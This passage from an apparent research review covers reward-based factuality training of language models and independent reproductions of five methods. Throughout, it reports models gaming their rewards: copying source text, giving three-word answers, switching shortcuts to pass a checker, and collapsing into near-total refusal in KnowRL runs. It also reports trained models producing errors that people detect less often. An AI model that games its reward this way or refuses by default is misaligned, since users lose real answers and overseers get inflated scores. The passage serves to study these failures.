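| GRPO | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| DPO | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8% |

With plain GRPO, the reward rose from 87.1% to 98.9% while the answers shrank to about a sentence of mostly copied text. The KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled. The copy penalty reduced copying, but the model then refused most questions. Each safeguard discouraged one shortcut, and the model switched to another kind of sentence that the checker would not reject.

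GRPO makes this worse by giving every sentence the advantage of the whole answer. In samples from untrained models, it would have reinforced 72.0% of the copied sentences whose probability it changed. The figure was 75.5% for supported sentences in the model's own words, so the training signal barely distinguishes between the two kinds of sentence.

Pham and colleagues' alternative, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), scores each sentence separately. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

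- Less than half of its words are in runs of five or more words that also appear in the passages.
- The checker does not accept it from the question alone.
- The checker gives it a probability p above 0.5 of being supported by the passages.

The credit is 1 + log₂ p, which is 0 when p is 0.5, 0.58 when p is 0.75 and 1 when p is 1. GRPO then compares each sentence's credit with the average over all sentences in all sampled answers to the question. A sentence that fails any test gets the lowest advantage in the group, even if the rest of the answer is excellent.

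Across four models and five datasets, ASC reduced the share of unsupported sentences among those in the model's own words by a median of 38%, and raised the number of supported ones per answer by a median of 46%. Copying, empty sentences and refusals all fell for every model on every dataset. Human annotators confirmed the improvement for Llama 3.1 8B on one dataset, where they found 33.2% of sentences unsupported before training and 24.8% after. Two judge models rated ASC's answers about as good overall as the original models'.

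All three tests contributed to this. When Pham and colleagues removed the copying test for Qwen3.5-9B, the share of copied text rose from 22.2% to 33.3%, above the original model's 28.1%. Without the test for empty sentences, the error rate on a dataset of experts' questions rose from 3.7% to 7.5%.

The method's reward gives the model no incentive to refuse, because an unsupported sentence and a refusal both earn 0. The trained models refused less often, even when the passages lacked the answer, and in those cases the judge preferred the original model's refusals. The copying test misses close paraphrases, although the trained models wrote fewer of these in 17 of the 20 combinations.

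### Very short answers

Precision can be misleading because it favours very short answers. Biographies from FAITH, one of the five methods that Amatya and colleagues tested, had an average precision of 37.4%, the highest of any model in the comparison, but they averaged only three words and 0.4 supported claims. Their recall was 1.9%, measured against a target of 20 supported claims.

FAITH first trains the model to imitate short reference answers, and that stage alone cut the average biography from 274 words to three. The length did not change during reinforcement learning, so the reward by itself does not explain the short biographies.

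Very short answers also make precision depend on how the test treats responses with no claims. On Alpaca-Fact, FAITH's precision was 10.1% when such responses counted as zero and 78.1% when Amatya and colleagues left them out.

The usual remedy is to reward the number of supported claims as well, but this can lead to the opposite problem. FactAlign, another of the five methods, uses an F1 score with a recall target of 100 supported claims. When Amatya and colleagues trained a small model with it, responses became shorter but contained 10.0 claims per 100 words instead of 7.7. Unsupported claims increased faster than supported ones.

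### Errors that people find hard to detect

A reward might also push a model towards errors that are hard to catch. The evidence comes from models that answer questions about images. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) used DAPO to train LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B to answer such questions correctly. They then collected 100 false sentences from the original model's image descriptions and 100 from the trained model's, and asked ten people whether each sentence matched its image. People detected 70.0% of the original model's errors but only 60.0% of the trained model's.

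Training cut the rate of wrong answers by 58% on questions about obvious errors, but by only 36% on questions about subtle errors. If the same happened in the descriptions, the remaining errors would be harder to spot on average, even if the model had not learned to hide them.

Pang and colleagues' remedy is to penalise errors more heavily when people tend to miss them. A correct answer earns 1, and a wrong one loses m(1 − a), where a is the share of people who judged the matching claim correctly. If m is 1, the penalty is 0.8 when 20% of people judged the claim correctly and 0.2 when 80% did. During training, m rises when the weighted error rate is above a set limit and falls when it is below. They also do not divide by the standard deviation, since doing so would cancel these differences.

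With this penalty, people detected 77.2% of the remaining errors. Accuracy on questions about subtle errors was 65.1%, compared with 56.8% for ordinary DAPO.

This experiment measured what people miss, so it does not show that text models shift towards claims their automatic checker cannot judge. Making such claims would raise the reward when only contradictions lose points, but lower it when every claim needs support.

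### Five methods rebuilt in their original setups

Amatya and colleagues ran the first independent test of five factuality methods. They tried to rebuild each method as its paper described, then used each one to train the same model.

- **FLAME** first trains the model on its own answers to factual prompts, then uses DPO on pairs ranked by precision.
- **FactAlign** labels whole responses and single sentences as desirable or undesirable, and trains on those labels instead of on pairs.
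- **KnowRL** uses GRPO with a three-outcome reward in which a refusal earns 1 point. It also scores the format and the facts in the reasoning.
- **Chen and colleagues' method** uses the precision and relevance terms discussed above, with no bonus for detail.
- **FAITH** estimates whether the model knows an answer, writes that estimate into the prompt and trains with PPO. Its rewards range from +2 to −2.

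None of the published results reproduced completely. The table shows gains in points unless marked otherwise. The test of KnowRL used the model that its developers released, and the other tests used models that Amatya and colleagues trained.

| Method and measure | Published | Independent test |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME: lead over standard training on biographies | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FLAME: win rate against standard training on general requests | 51.2% | 37.7% |
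| FactAlign: F1 | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL: accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions | 1.92% to 4.56% | 2.00% to 5.71% |
| Chen and colleagues: precision on biographies | +21.2 | +1.1 |
| Chen and colleagues: precision on Alpaca-Fact | +19.5 | +2.8 |
| FAITH: precision on questions the model should know | +1.2 | +0.3 |

In the independent test, FLAME improved factuality, but by less than its developers had reported. The test also did not reproduce their finding of no loss in helpfulness. The researchers who ran it had to use substitutes for unreleased reward models and a retired judge model, which may explain part of the difference.

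FactAlign's released model did improve on its starting model, by 2.7 points, with 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones. The retrained version left out a general-purpose training dataset. The original paper also found a small loss without that data, so the mixture of training data may matter more than the factuality labels.

FAITH's model almost never refused, although its own estimates marked 17% to 56% of questions as ones it could not answer.

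### KnowRL's collapse into refusal

KnowRL's answering threshold is two thirds, so its reward often favours refusal. Its developers therefore first train the model to imitate example answers, to keep the later training stable. The table shows how often the model refused in five runs, which differed in their training settings and in whether they included this supervised stage. The released code uses different settings from the paper, including a learning rate ten times as high.

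| Run | First fifth of training | Middle fifth | Final fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised stage, paper's settings | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| No supervised stage, paper's settings | 7.2% | 33.7% | 96.8% |
| Same, with an error in the factuality reward's input fixed | 7.4% | 82.2% | 98.3% |
| No supervised stage, released settings | 65.2% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Supervised stage, released settings | 0.9% | 85.2% | 98.4% |

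The supervised stage prevented collapse only at the lower learning rate. It may have helped by leaving GRPO with few refusals to reinforce. In an earlier test on 300 questions, this stage cut refusals from 22.7% to 3.7%.

The stable run did not find the best policy for its reward. Its average reward was about −0.64, whereas a model that refused every question would have earned at least 0, even if it lost a point each time for bad formatting. The model kept answering because training had not yet moved it towards refusal.

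The released KnowRL model has a different problem. On 500 SimpleQA questions, its refusals rose from 10.2% to 93.0% after training. Its score, which leaves out refusals, rose from 2.00% (9 right out of 449 attempts) to 5.71% (2 out of 35), close to the published improvement. A model that was right 2% of the time would get at least 2 out of 35 right about 15% of the time by luck, so the higher score is not evidence that the remaining answers became more reliable.

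The training had some benefit, because it cut wrong answers from 440 to 33. The trained model would therefore score much higher with any substantial penalty for errors. With a penalty of 1, its score per 100 questions would rise from −86 to −6, although refusing every question would still score 0. On the published measure, this large increase in caution appears as an increase in accuracy.

### All five methods on Llama 3.1 8B

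To compare the methods directly, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with each one and tested it on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, TruthfulQA (which asks about common misconceptions), and two sets of long answers. The SimpleQA column gives the percentage correct, then the percentage wrong. The last two columns give precision, then the number of supported claims per answer.

| Method | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA correct | Biographies | Alpaca-Fact |
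|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4 / 15.4 | 41.6% | 35.1% / 12.0 | 61.8% / 19.9 |
| FLAME | 3.2 / 11.7 | 42.4% | 33.8% / 10.6 | 62.1% / 18.2 |
| FactAlign | 3.2 / 15.5 | 43.5% | 34.3% / 11.7 | 59.8% / 18.1 |
| KnowRL | 3.2 / 14.6 | 40.3% | 28.1% / 11.3 | 58.2% / 20.8 |
| Chen and colleagues | 5.2 / 53.4 | 23.1% | 34.2% / 10.1 | 62.4% / 17.6 |
| FAITH | 4.9 / 95.1 | 17.0% | 37.4% / 0.4 | 10.1% / 0.1 |

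No method substantially improved on the untrained model. After the researchers removed irrelevant claims, only two gains were statistically significant, both on biographies. FAITH improved precision, which reflects its three-word answers. Chen and colleagues' method increased F1 by 0.017, but this gain was no longer significant when the researchers raised the target number of claims from 20 to 23.

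The largest changes on SimpleQA do not show up in accuracy. Chen and colleagues' method raised correct answers by 1.8 percentage points but wrong ones by 38, because the model abstained much less. FLAME reduced wrong answers by 3.7 points while giving almost as many correct ones. This would be an improvement if errors were penalised, although the researchers tested only accuracy for statistical significance.

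Most of these changes came from the supervised stages. After its supervised stage alone, the model trained with Chen and colleagues' method answered 5.4% of SimpleQA questions correctly and abstained on 41.6%. For the methods with a separate supervised stage, the later stage changed accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 points and precision on long answers by less than 3 points. The results were similar whether the later stage used online reinforcement learning or fixed preference data.

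### How much the failed reproductions count against the methods

The direct comparison is weak evidence against the rewards, because the training may have been too limited to test them. Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once, and they ran Chen and colleagues' method for 400 steps, about 11% of the original training. They also used small adapters, which add a few trainable weights and leave the original ones fixed, whereas Chen and colleagues updated the whole model.

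Over those 400 steps, the average reward rose only from 0.704 to 0.718, which is too small an increase to show whether a higher reward makes answers more factual. The gains in precision were roughly a tenth of the published ones, about what a tenth of the training might produce. FLAME had a similar problem, since the trained model's answers scored slightly lower on FLAME's own reward than the untrained model's answers.

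Other findings do not depend on the small training budget. The researchers trained all the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model for FLAME's original setup, and FLAME's helpfulness claim still did not hold. KnowRL's misleading score comes from the model that its developers trained and released. The reward for irrelevant claims follows from Chen and colleagues' formula, so longer training would give a model more time to exploit it.
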